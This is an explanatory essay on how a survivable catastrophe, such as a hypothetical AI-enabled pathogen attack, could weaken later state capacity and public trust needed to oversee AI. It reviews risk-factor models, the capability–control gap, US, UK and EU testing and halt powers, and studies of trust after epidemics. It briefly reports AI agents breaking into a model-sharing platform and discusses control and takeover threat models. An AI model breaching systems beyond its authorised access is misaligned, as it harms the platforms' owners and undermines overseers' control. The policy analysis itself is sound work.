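# How a Catastrophe Could Weaken Later Oversight of AI: State Capacity and Public Trust

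## What is the argument that a catastrophe could weaken later oversight of AI?

AI oversight is the work of testing, monitoring, licensing and investigating AI systems and, if needed, stopping their development or use. Governments do some of this work, relying on paid specialists, tax money, laws and a public that mostly believes them. A large disaster can weaken all of these. Several writers on extreme risks have therefore suggested that even if humanity survives a catastrophe, governments could be less able to control advanced AI afterwards.

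The argument is that a catastrophe could leave a government standing but make its later decisions about AI worse than they would otherwise have been. In a hypothetical case, a small group uses an AI system to design a pathogen and releases it, killing three million people in a dozen countries over eighteen months. No government falls, courts and elections continue, and the economy is growing again by the third year. In the fifth year, an AI company asks one of these governments for permission to release a system far more capable than the one the attackers used. The government has to find out what the new system can do, judge whether the company's own safety tests are reliable and, if the findings are bad, refuse permission and enforce the refusal. By then, half of the scientists who worked on the outbreak have resigned, and interest on the emergency debt has used up the money that would have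 paid for their replacements. The two main parties blame each other for the deaths, and a third of voters think the government hid where the pathogen came from.

### Catastrophe, capacity and trust

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes extinction and irreversible collapse or tyranny. A sub-existential catastrophe kills or harms people on a very large scale but does not end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws the boundary more exactly. A catastrophe may count as survivable if humans live on, if enough of civilisation's capacity remains or can return, and if people keep or can regain a meaningful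 say over their future. So if a disaster sets off a slow chain of events that ends in permanent loss, nobody could classify it correctly on the day it happens.

Writers disagree about how large an event must be to count as a catastrophe. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a 2023 briefing note for the United Nations disaster-risk office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues use a common shorthand for a global catastrophe, the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, and admit that the figure is arbitrary. They estimate that COVID-19 killed 6 to 20 million people, around 0.1 per cent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also counts events that kill several million people or severely disrupt the global political order. The invented attack meets this lower threshold but falls far short of the higher one. The same is true of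 nearly every disaster whose aftermath anyone has been able to study, so evidence about aftermaths comes almost entirely from events much smaller than the ones that worry people most.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished a state's power to make decisions without consulting anyone from its power to carry them out across its territory. A dictator can issue any decree he likes and still fail to collect taxes in a neighboring province. The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson study fiscal capacity, the ability to raise revenue, and legal capacity, by which they mostly mean the ability to enforce contracts and protect property. The political scientists Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman, who built a measure for comparing countries, also include administrative capacity, which depends on competent officials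 and working records. To oversee AI, a government needs revenue to pay for testers and computing power, and officials who can understand test results. It also needs legal powers that go beyond enforcing contracts, such as the power to demand a company's test results or block a release.

Institutional trust is people's belief that a public body is competent and acts in their interest; researchers usually measure it with surveys. Trust and capacity reinforce each other, since people who trust an agency are more willing to fund it, work for it and give it information. But one can rise while the other falls. Support for leaders often jumps in the first weeks of a crisis, which political scientists call the rally effect, even as the crisis exhausts staff and uses up the budget. Years later, the agency may be well funded and have new powers because of the emergency, but the public may no longer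 trust it. In the fifth-year decision, an agency without testers would approve a dangerous system because it could not detect the danger. An agency that detected the danger but had lost the public's trust might lose the political fight over its refusal.

### Survivable disasters as risk factors

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) links survivable catastrophes to unsurvivable ones through the idea of an existential risk factor. Such a factor need not destroy humanity itself but raises the chance that something else will. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paraphrase, a factor can also work by reducing our ability to respond, which is the part of the definition that matters here.

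Ord makes the idea measurable, at least in principle, by comparing two levels of the same factor. Let X be an existential catastrophe, f the level of the factor, f_now its present level and f_min the lowest level it could have. The factor's contribution to existential risk is

$$\Pr(X \mid f = f_{\text{now}}) - \Pr(X \mid f = f_{\text{min}})$$

Ord's main example is war between great powers. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, reproduces the passage where he puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He guesses that roughly a tenth of that risk would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight. That is about 1.7 percentage points, more than he assigns to most of the specific risks in the book. These are one philosopher's estimates, and he says that precision is impossible.

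The same notes include Ord's claim most relevant to AI oversight, that many risks of global catastrophe are also existential risk factors, "since humanity may be more vulnerable following a global catastrophe". He mentions nuclear winter and climate change, and he lists strong institutions among the "security factors" that reduce risk. The compiler of the notes puts these among the claims for which the chapter gives little or no support, but grants that they may have intuitive appeal. That assessment seems fair.

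For a catastrophe that has not happened yet, Ord's difference takes a simple form. Call the catastrophe C and its probability p. The lowest possible level of the factor is p = 0, so the contribution becomes

$$p \times [\Pr(X \mid C) - \Pr(X \mid \text{no } C)]$$

If p were 10 per cent and the bracket 2 percentage points, the contribution would be 0.2 points. The bracket has to be estimated with everything else held fixed. A world careless enough to let somebody kill three million people with an AI system is probably careless in other ways, so it would face a higher existential risk even if the attack did its institutions no harm. The bracket should exclude that extra risk, because the attack is evidence of it rather than its cause.

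GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) makes an earlier and longer version of this argument. The post explains the priorities of the Open Philanthropy Project, which looked for ways to reduce such risks. GiveWell guesses that the chance of a catastrophe killing hundreds of millions of people and civilisation never fully recovering is in the same ballpark as the direct risk of extinction. Such catastrophes are much likelier than ones that kill everyone, and there is some chance, highly uncertain and well under a half, that civilisation would never fully recover from one. GiveWell was responding to some people who care above all about the very long term and hold that only extinction really matters, because humanity would recover from anything less and its eventual prospects would hardly change.

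The case for that chance of non-recovery rests mostly on ignorance. Historians do not agree on what caused the Industrial Revolution, so nobody can say what would stop its effects from continuing. The Second World War killed 2 to 4 per cent of the world's people. The Black Death killed perhaps 17 to 45 per cent, but it struck before rapid progress began, so there was less progress to interrupt. GiveWell compares this to a gardener who has seen very few saplings and has to guess whether one that has lost 40 per cent of its branches will still become a redwood. Such ignorance is a good reason not to be confident of recovery, but a poor basis for estimating its probability. GiveWell also grants that most of the disasters on its own list do not seem to have jeopardised civilisation's progress.

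The argument about AI assumes much less, since it can hold even if civilisation recovers. A loss of government competence that was repaired within fifteen years would barely affect GiveWell's assessment, but it could matter a great deal if decisions about the most powerful AI systems were made during those years. The argument therefore depends on recovery time, meaning how long staff, money or trust takes to return to its earlier level, relative to the speed of AI progress.

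### Threats that damage the response

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how such damage might build up. The usual picture is of one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking control, which Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls decisive risk. In accumulative risk, smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken the systems that society relies on, until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. In the paper's fictional example, set in 2040, society has been worn down by years of fake media, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and automation that has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and the distrust caused by fake media makes it harder to restore order. Nations busy with their own breakdowns cannot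 coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The hypothetical pathogen attack reverses the order, with the large shock first and the gradual weakening after it. Both scenarios assume that disasters can reduce a society's resilience faster than it recovers. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process shows partial recoveries along a worsening trend, but whether real societies would follow that pattern is an empirical question. The paper considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. This is a good reason to expect damage to spread quickly, but it doesn't show how long the damage would last.

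*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this mechanism a disempowerment spiral, a feedback loop in which a threat reduces the victim's capacity to respond to it. For example, HIV destroys the immune system that would fight it, and a criminal gang can intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police until nobody in the city can act against it. The post divides the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and coordination (getting people to act together). Past a critical threshold, the victim cannot recover without outside help, and this threshold usually comes well before the victim is at its weakest. For AI, it could be a single release decision, made while the country still seemed to be in fairly good order.

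Strictly, the hypothetical attack begins a spiral only if weaker oversight then lets through more harm from AI. An earthquake or natural pandemic that crippled AI oversight would instead be a case of what the post calls broad disempowerment, in which one kind of harm leaves society vulnerable to another, as HIV leaves patients vulnerable to infections that a healthy body would fight off. The argument about oversight covers both cases. The post concedes that it lacks "a tight argument" that most existential risk takes this form. It also raises the objection that humanity may never have been strong enough to control the threat, in which case losing strength changes little.

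Stauffer and colleagues come closest to offering evidence. They used a literature review, expert consultations and 254 survey responses to pick out ten hazards, from a list of 302, that could escalate into global catastrophe. They concluded that such hazards tend to overwhelm established response capacity and erode trust and cooperation. Their example of overwhelmed capacity is Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,200 people in 2005 while local, state and federal bodies struggled to respond. Their example of eroded cooperation is the Cold War. But Katrina is a case of government failing during a disaster, and the Cold War is a case of mistrust between rival powers, so neither shows that a disaster can leave a government weaker years later.

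### The four steps

Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. The catastrophe lowers state capacity, institutional trust or both.
2. The loss lasts until governments face important decisions about AI.
3. The loss reaches the particular bodies that oversee AI.
4. Weaker oversight raises the chance of a worse outcome, up to an existential catastrophe.

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each link in a chain like this needs its own argument, since evidence for one link does not support the next. The probabilities of the links also multiply. If the first three links had probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, each given the ones before it, the whole sequence up to weaker oversight would have a probability of about 0.18, even though each link was at least as likely as not.

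Each link can fail in its own way. A loss of trust may be real and gone within a year. A loss of staff may be lasting but confined to hospitals, while the office that tests AI models keeps everyone. And weaker oversight may turn out to make no difference, either because it was too weak to begin with or because the catastrophe has also slowed the AI companies. Sienicki and Sienicki's capability–control gap is useful on this last possibility. They write it as

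$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

where the terms stand for what AI systems can do at time t and for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither has an agreed unit, as they say, so the formula is shorthand. A catastrophe can act on both terms, though. If it wrecks chip factories or frightens off investors, the gap could narrow while the regulators are falling apart. The argument needs control to suffer more than capability does, and the bad case is the disaster that leaves the data centres running and empties the ministry.

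A catastrophe could weaken later oversight of AI in four main ways. First, agencies could lose expertise as specialists die, burn out, resign or move to emergency work, and an agency that cannot interpret a safety test has to take the company's word for it. Second, emergency spending and lost revenue leave debts, and a small new office with few defenders is easy to cut. Third, political agreement could break down as parties quarrel over blame and governments that distrust each other become more inclined to race. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn that a growing sense of an AI arms race could inhibit international coordination and discourage safety precautions. Fourth, people could lose trust in an agency and dismiss both its warnings and its reassurances. These problems can make each other worse, as when a divided legislature blocks the budget that would have rehired the specialists.

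### The rival view

Other people would expect the same attack to strengthen oversight. Before any disaster, the danger from advanced AI is a forecast on which experts differ, and the cost of regulating falls at once on companies that can lobby, while the benefit is spread thinly over everybody. Three million deaths would change that, partly because investigators could find out which system the attackers used, which safeguards failed and what test would have caught the problem, none of which forecasting can reveal. Politicians who had blocked licensing would be under too much pressure to keep doing so, and legislatures might pass within months laws they had argued over for years. Once an emergency has produced an agency with staff and a budget, governments seldom dismantle it completely, a pattern economists call the ratchet effect. Drug disasters strengthened the regulation of medicines in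 the United States in a similar way.

The view is stronger because AI oversight is young and small. An office with few people and few powers has little to lose, and a law passed after a disaster could make it many times larger. Someone who reasons this way need not welcome the attack, but would expect the bracket in Ord's difference to be negative, because a world that had suffered the attack would face less existential risk afterwards than one that had not.

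Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion, as in this example with invented numbers. If there is the same 0.175 chance that a catastrophe leaves AI oversight weaker, and weaker oversight adds 4 percentage points of existential risk, the expected harm is 0.7 points. If there is also a 0.2 chance that the catastrophe leaves oversight much stronger, and this removes 4 points of risk, the expected benefit is 0.8 points, so the catastrophe is slightly protective overall. Nobody knows any of these figures well enough to determine by argument alone whether the net effect is harmful or protective.

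The kind of catastrophe probably matters a good deal. An attack carried out with AI directs public anger and investigations at AI. A financial crash or an earthquake takes up the same money and attention, but people learn nothing about AI models from it, so the rival view is much weaker in those cases, while the four steps still apply. Both views could also be right about the same country. A legislature might pass a strict licensing law in the first year after an attack, but when a license application arrives in the fifth year, the agency might have the power to refuse it and too few people who can tell whether it should.

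## What does overseeing AI require, and how much of it exists today?

Overseeing AI takes legal powers and skilled people, among other things, and a catastrophe would be unlikely to remove them all equally. It could only remove oversight that already exists, and in late 2026 that oversight is patchy. Companies let governments test their best models, and a few American states have put reporting duties into law. When Washington forced two models off the market in June, it had to use an export law.

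### Six tasks and what they use up

Overseeing AI involves testing models, receiving incident reports, auditing companies' safety practices, investigating when something goes wrong, ordering a halt, and negotiating with other states. Officials need specialist staff, computing power, legal authority and access to what companies know. They also need public consent, meaning that enough people accept burdens such as taxes, delayed products and lost sales for the work to continue. The tasks depend on these inputs roughly as follows.

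| Task | Specialist staff | Computing power | Legal authority | Company information | Public consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Many, of a scarce kind | A great deal | None while companies volunteer | The model itself, ideally before release | Little |
| Receiving incident reports | A few, to sort and follow up | Little | Needed, or companies choose what to report | Everything depends on it | Little |
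| Auditing | Many, though private firms can supply them | Some | Needed for unwilling companies | Internal records and interviews | Little |
| Investigating | Few, but expert and free at short notice | Some, to reproduce what happened | Power to demand evidence | Logs that only the company holds | Some, since people must believe the findings |
| Ordering a halt | A handful | Little | More than any other task | Enough to know what to stop | More than any other task |
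| Negotiating with states | Diplomats, and experts who can check compliance | Some | Power to bind one's own companies | Enough to verify a deal | A good deal |

Testing needs the most people and machines, but it requires no law as long as the companies cooperate. A few officials can order a halt in an afternoon, but only if the law allows it and the public will tolerate it.

### Testing

To test a model, specialists try to make it do harmful things, such as breaking into a secured network or helping a novice make a pathogen, and measure how far it gets. Ideally they do this before release, on a version without the usual safeguards, because a model's refusals hide what it could do for someone who got around them. Only the developer can supply such a version.

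In the United States this work falls to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The "super intelligence" in its current name is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties including making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers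 often supplied versions with weakened safeguards, according to Executive Gov. That month it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

All this runs on very little money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), while the think tank IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for forty specialists and leave nothing for computers. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law, rename it again, and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient. He proposed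 $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the center needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. Even if the bill passes, Congress will still have to appropriate the money. Until a bill like this passes, the center's existence depends on the support of the executive branch.

It has also lacked stable leadership. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Commerce officials had considered Fall's appointment interim and expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the Associated Press found that the "tiny" center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety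 are reporting*, 2026). PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026), describes a recent request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office.

NIST still lists new guidance documents and an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. But tests of a Chinese model do little to help Americans judge what American companies sell them. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let CAISI resume publishing its evaluations of frontier models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

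Some American testing capacity is outside CAISI. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told the National Security Agency (NSA) and other departments to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. He also told them to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under the order, none of this may be read as a mandatory license. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The NSA has far more staff and computers than CAISI, so the federal government can do more testing than CAISI's budget suggests, at least for hacking, but outsiders can't check how well it does so.

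Britain has more publicly documented capacity. According to the 2025–26 annual report of the science ministry, DSIT, the AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. In a 2026 job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI. However, it is not a regulator, and it sees models through access agreements with their developers. The British government had pledged to regulate AI but, according to the London policy institute Chatham House, has since put American investment first. The AI Security Institute also lists an interim director, so neither of these two testing bodies has had a settled head.

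Overseeing AI requires computing power, because many tests let a model try a task repeatedly or work on it for a long time, and a model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a large one. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported a July warning from the British institute that policymakers could underestimate models by testing them on small budgets, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An agency that loses part of its computing budget can keep issuing results, but they will look more reassuring than before.

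### Reports and audits

Reporting takes few resources, and American statutes cover it better than any other oversight task. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). For the smallest company the law covers, the maximum first fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, so a large natural disaster would overwhelm that office even if no AI company were affected.

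No comparable duty exists at the federal level. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, began a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders, the defense undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system for the laboratories (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, so it is unclear what consequences a company would face for not reporting.

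The European Union has the broadest statute. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself, impose fines and ultimately restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Chatham House puts funding for implementing and enforcing the whole Act, which covers far more than frontier models, at €1 billion. Most large developers have also signed a code of practice for complying with the Act, which Chatham House calls contested, non-binding and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. The companies are mostly American, and a government that wanted US help after a disaster might hesitate to fine them.

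Auditors examine the company rather than the model. They check whether it ran the tests it promised, who could overrule the safety team, and what happened to the warnings. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump has called it "morally binding". Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Illinois went further in July with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, July 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). A cut in public budgets doesn't put private auditors out of work,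 but if the companies choose and pay them, they have an obvious reason to be lenient.

Congress could set these state laws aside. A bipartisan House draft would override many state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), but its federal provisions on frontier models might replace some of what it removed. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

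### Investigations and halts

Investigation is the weakest of the six tasks in the United States. AI has no counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, whose staff can take charge of a plane crash investigation and subpoena the airline's records. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, FedScoop reported that Obernolte said the episode underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission. CAISI's published duties do not include investigating accidents, though it has advised developers on preparing for incidents and responding to them. State attorneys general and the courts can demand documents under general law, but the process is slow, and someone still has to understand the documents. The company holds the logs that show what its model did and employs the people best able to read them.

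In June, the government's power to order a halt proved larger than the statutes suggested. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order disclaiming any licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, and Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had to switch the models off for everybody. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that the NSA, which was using Mythos, was among those affected. Officials first restored access for around 100 organisations. DW reported that they lifted the controls altogether about three weeks after the ban. In the meantime, OpenAI had agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

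Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps add up to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The organisation is a political opponent of the administration, but it grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. A government with almost no AI regulator took a leading model off the market within a day, so it could still be possible to do this after a catastrophe that caused heavy losses of staff. But the government used export controls, which were made for another purpose and cover access by foreigners. A company that could reliably exclude foreigners might go on selling to Americans, or running a dangerous model in-house with American staff. The action was also discretionary,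 so the next administration may decline to do the same.

Congress has not filled the gap. In August, the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee vote, and a Democratic member hoped to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a Democrat and a Republican, urged the administration to make federal standards and independent testing mandatory (CyberScoop, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

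### Agreements between states

A catastrophe would damage international negotiation least, because negotiation has produced so little that is binding. Chatham House describes three obstacles. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and sees no need to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. UN bodies work by consensus and lack enforcement powers and technical staff. Chatham House thinks lasting cooperation may come only after a crisis, so it partly agrees with those who expect disasters to strengthen oversight.

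Technical staff do cooperate internationally, below the level of treaties. The American and British institutes have tested models together, and an international network of such bodies publishes shared testing practices. So the people who could one day check whether a rival was keeping an agreement are largely the same few who test models now. But CAISI, the American institute, is instructed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" in its dealings abroad.

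### What would stop first

Industry estimates cited by Chatham House put the largest data-center operators' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion, or about $60 million an hour. CAISI's appropriation for the year equals ten minutes of that spending. The comparison is a little unfair because an overseer doesn't need to build data centers, but Chatham House also estimates that the original budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, £100 million over two years, was less than a major laboratory spends in a week. Governments can still attract good people. The institute employs senior former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who could presumably return to industry if it became a worse place to work.

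A loss of staff would stop serious testing and investigation first. A hundred technical staff divided among hacking, biology, chemistry and models that evade control would leave perhaps two dozen per subject, and only some of those could lead a test. If six key biology staff left to fight an epidemic, the biology work might stop for a year or more. These people would be in especially high demand if the epidemic were AI-made. Negotiators would lose their technical advisers at the same time.

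Lost goodwill could stop testing even if every tester stayed. Companies now have reasons to cooperate, including free expert scrutiny, good relations with a large customer and, since June, the knowledge of what happened to Anthropic. But after a disaster, lawyers for a company whose model may have helped to kill people would advise it to hand over only what it had to, which under voluntary agreements is almost nothing. The government could also end the federal arrangements, since a president can revoke an executive order in a day.

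The duties in state and European law would last longest, because repealing a statute takes a majority and filing a report takes a company only a few hours. But the reports could go to an office with nobody left to read them. Officials could probably still improvise a halt, but without testers they might learn which model to stop only after it had done damage. Congress could restore CAISI's $10 million in a single vote, but finding and training forty specialists would take much longer.

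## Do people trust their government less after a disaster?

Ordering a halt to an AI system takes few officials but a lot of public consent, so it matters how a catastrophe would affect people's trust in government. The two standard predictions contradict each other.

One prediction is that trust will rise, because people under threat want their leaders to succeed and opposition politicians criticise them less for a while. The political scientist John Mueller described this rally effect in 1970, in a study of the popularity of American presidents from Truman to Johnson, and later writers have applied it to disasters. Some people expect the goodwill to last. In the Italian survey behind *All We Need Is Trust*, from the first year of COVID-19, 54.4 per cent of respondents predicted that trust in public institutions would be higher after the pandemic. The opposite prediction is that people will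 blame the government for failing to protect them. Both could come true for the same government, with a rally in the first month and blame by the second year.

### Forty-seven epidemics

*The Political Scar of Epidemics* (Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy, 2024) is the largest study of the question. It uses the Gallup World Poll, an annual survey of about 1,000 people in each country, with answers from about 750,000 people in 142 countries between 2006 and 2018. Gallup asked whether people had confidence in their national government and in the honesty of elections, and whether they approved of their country's leadership. The study matches these answers with a database of 47 epidemics and pandemics since 1970, including cholera, Ebola and the 2009 H1N1 influenza. Many were small, since ten deaths were enough for inclusion.

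The study rests on the impressionable-years hypothesis, the idea that people form political attitudes between the ages of 18 and 25 and then largely keep them. For each respondent *i*, the economists averaged the share of the country's population that epidemics affected in each of those eight years:

$$E_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{a=18}^{25}\frac{\text{people affected when } i \text{ was aged } a}{\text{population}}$$

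Here "affected" means needing immediate help, such as medical treatment, food or shelter. The highest exposure in the data is 0.032, which is equivalent to about a quarter of the population needing help in one year, followed or preceded by seven years with no epidemic. The average is about 0.002, and roughly 55 per cent of respondents had no exposure.

After adjusting for country, age, birth year, income and survey year, the economists found that people with the highest exposure were 5.1 percentage points less likely than those with none to have confidence in the national government, and 7.2 points less likely to believe that elections were honest. These are large differences, because only about half of all respondents answered yes to each question.

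These figures come from a comparison that does not account for everything that changed in a country from one year to the next, such as the arrival of a new president. The paper's introduction gives them after describing a stricter comparison, between people of different ages within the same country and survey year. Eichengreen and colleagues ran that comparison too, and the last column here multiplies its coefficients by the highest exposure, as they did for the headline figures.

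| Question | Share answering yes | Loss at highest exposure, looser comparison | Loss at highest exposure, same country and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in national government | 50% | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Approval of the country's leadership | 51% | 6.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Confidence in honest elections | 51% | 7.2 points | 3.8 points |

The smaller losses are still statistically distinguishable from zero, but the economists prefer the larger ones because the strict comparison measures only the extra loss among the young. It compares people who lived through the same epidemic at different ages, such as 20 and 45, so any loss of trust that both groups share cancels out. The looser figures, however, may also reflect other things that happened in the same countries in the same years. The loss of confidence in government among the most exposed young people is probably between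 1.6 and 5.1 points.

The working paper that preceded the article, Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy (2021), includes a test that covers adults of all ages. It compares countries where the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared an epidemic of SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola or Zika with other countries. Political trust moved in parallel in the two groups before the declarations and diverged afterwards. Two years later, approval of leaders in the affected countries had fallen by more than 6 points. An annual poll would miss a rally that lasted only a few weeks, so there may have been one, but the results suggest that it had ended by the second year.

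Eichengreen and colleagues found that only large epidemics had a significant effect on trust, and that the loss grew with the severity of the epidemic. Losses were clear in the top 2 per cent of exposures, a group that includes Peru and Bangladesh in 1991 and Haiti in 2010. At the average exposure, the headline coefficient implies a loss of about 0.3 points, too small for politicians to notice. This makes the study more useful for thinking about catastrophes, because its result does not come from the many small outbreaks in the database. Still, even the worst of these epidemics killed far fewer people than the three million in the hypothetical AI-made one.

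The loss of trust appeared only in democracies. People elsewhere may expect less of their governments, or they may be less candid with pollsters. The economists checked the second possibility by dropping the tenth of the data in which leaders had suspiciously high approval, and the result hardly changed. Most bodies that test or regulate frontier AI today are in democracies, where, on this evidence, a badly handled epidemic does lasting damage to public trust.

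### Tests that should find nothing

Countries with many epidemics tend to be poor, and poor countries often have bad governments, which lower trust even without an epidemic. Much of the study therefore consists of placebo tests, in which the economists repeated the analysis in places where an epidemic should have had no effect. Any effect they found there would have had some other cause.

The first check was to move the age window. Exposure at ages 2 to 9, 10 to 17 or 26 to 33 made no difference to later trust, so the result doesn't simply reflect growing up in a country that was in trouble for decades. Moving the window one year at a time showed that the effect peaked at ages 16 to 23, slightly earlier than the theory predicts. Because these tests also used the strict comparison, they show only that other age groups lost no *extra* trust, and they can't rule out a loss that everybody shared.

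In the working paper, the economists replaced infectious diseases with heart disease, cancer and other illnesses that do not spread, and found no comparable loss of political trust, which counts against general ill health as the cause. They also treated immigrants aged 30 or over who had arrived within the past five years as if they had spent their youth in their new country. That country's past epidemics had no bearing on their trust, as one would expect if people have to live through an epidemic to be affected by it. When the economists assigned each of the other respondents to a random country, the effect disappeared, so the statistical method alone does not produce it.

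The most informative test used different questions. Living through an epidemic in youth had no effect on people's confidence in the military, the banks or the media, on whether they had friends or relatives to count on, or on whether they had recently helped a stranger. So the epidemics did not make people gloomier about everything. But people who had lived through one did have less confidence in the health system. They seem to have lost confidence only in the institutions that were supposed to deal with the disease.

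These tests cannot separate the effects of an epidemic from those of the economic damage it causes. People with the highest exposure later earned about 5 per cent less than people with none and were 3 percentage points less likely to have a job. The main analysis already controls for income, so lower earnings cannot explain the whole loss of trust, but the economists think hardship is part of the cause. The distinction matters little for AI oversight, because a catastrophe would also cause an economic slump.

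### How long the loss lasts

To measure how long the loss of trust lasted, Eichengreen and colleagues repeated the analysis on people aged 26 to 35, then 27 to 36, and so on. In the youngest group, about nine years after exposure, the loss was up to four times the average for all ages. It stayed about the same for the next six groups and then shrank. By ages 36 to 45, about 19 years after exposure, it had almost disappeared.

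The hypothetical decision in the fifth year after an AI-made epidemic would fall well within that period, but the people whose trust stayed lower would be a small part of the electorate. Suppose that those who were 18 to 25 during the epidemic make up an eighth of adults, and that their confidence in the government falls by 20 points, four times the headline figure. The national average would then fall by 2.5 points, which would hardly decide whether a regulator's refusal stands. A loss across all ages, like the 6-point fall in approval of leaders, would matter more, but that estimate covers only the first two years, and nobody has shown that the loss lasts longer.

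The loss of trust affects what people do. In two other international surveys, respondents who had lived through epidemics between the ages of 18 and 25 were more likely to have joined lawful demonstrations, and in one of the surveys they were less likely to have voted in recent national elections. If an agency had just refused a licence, such people might protest against it or in support of it.

### Weak governments lose more

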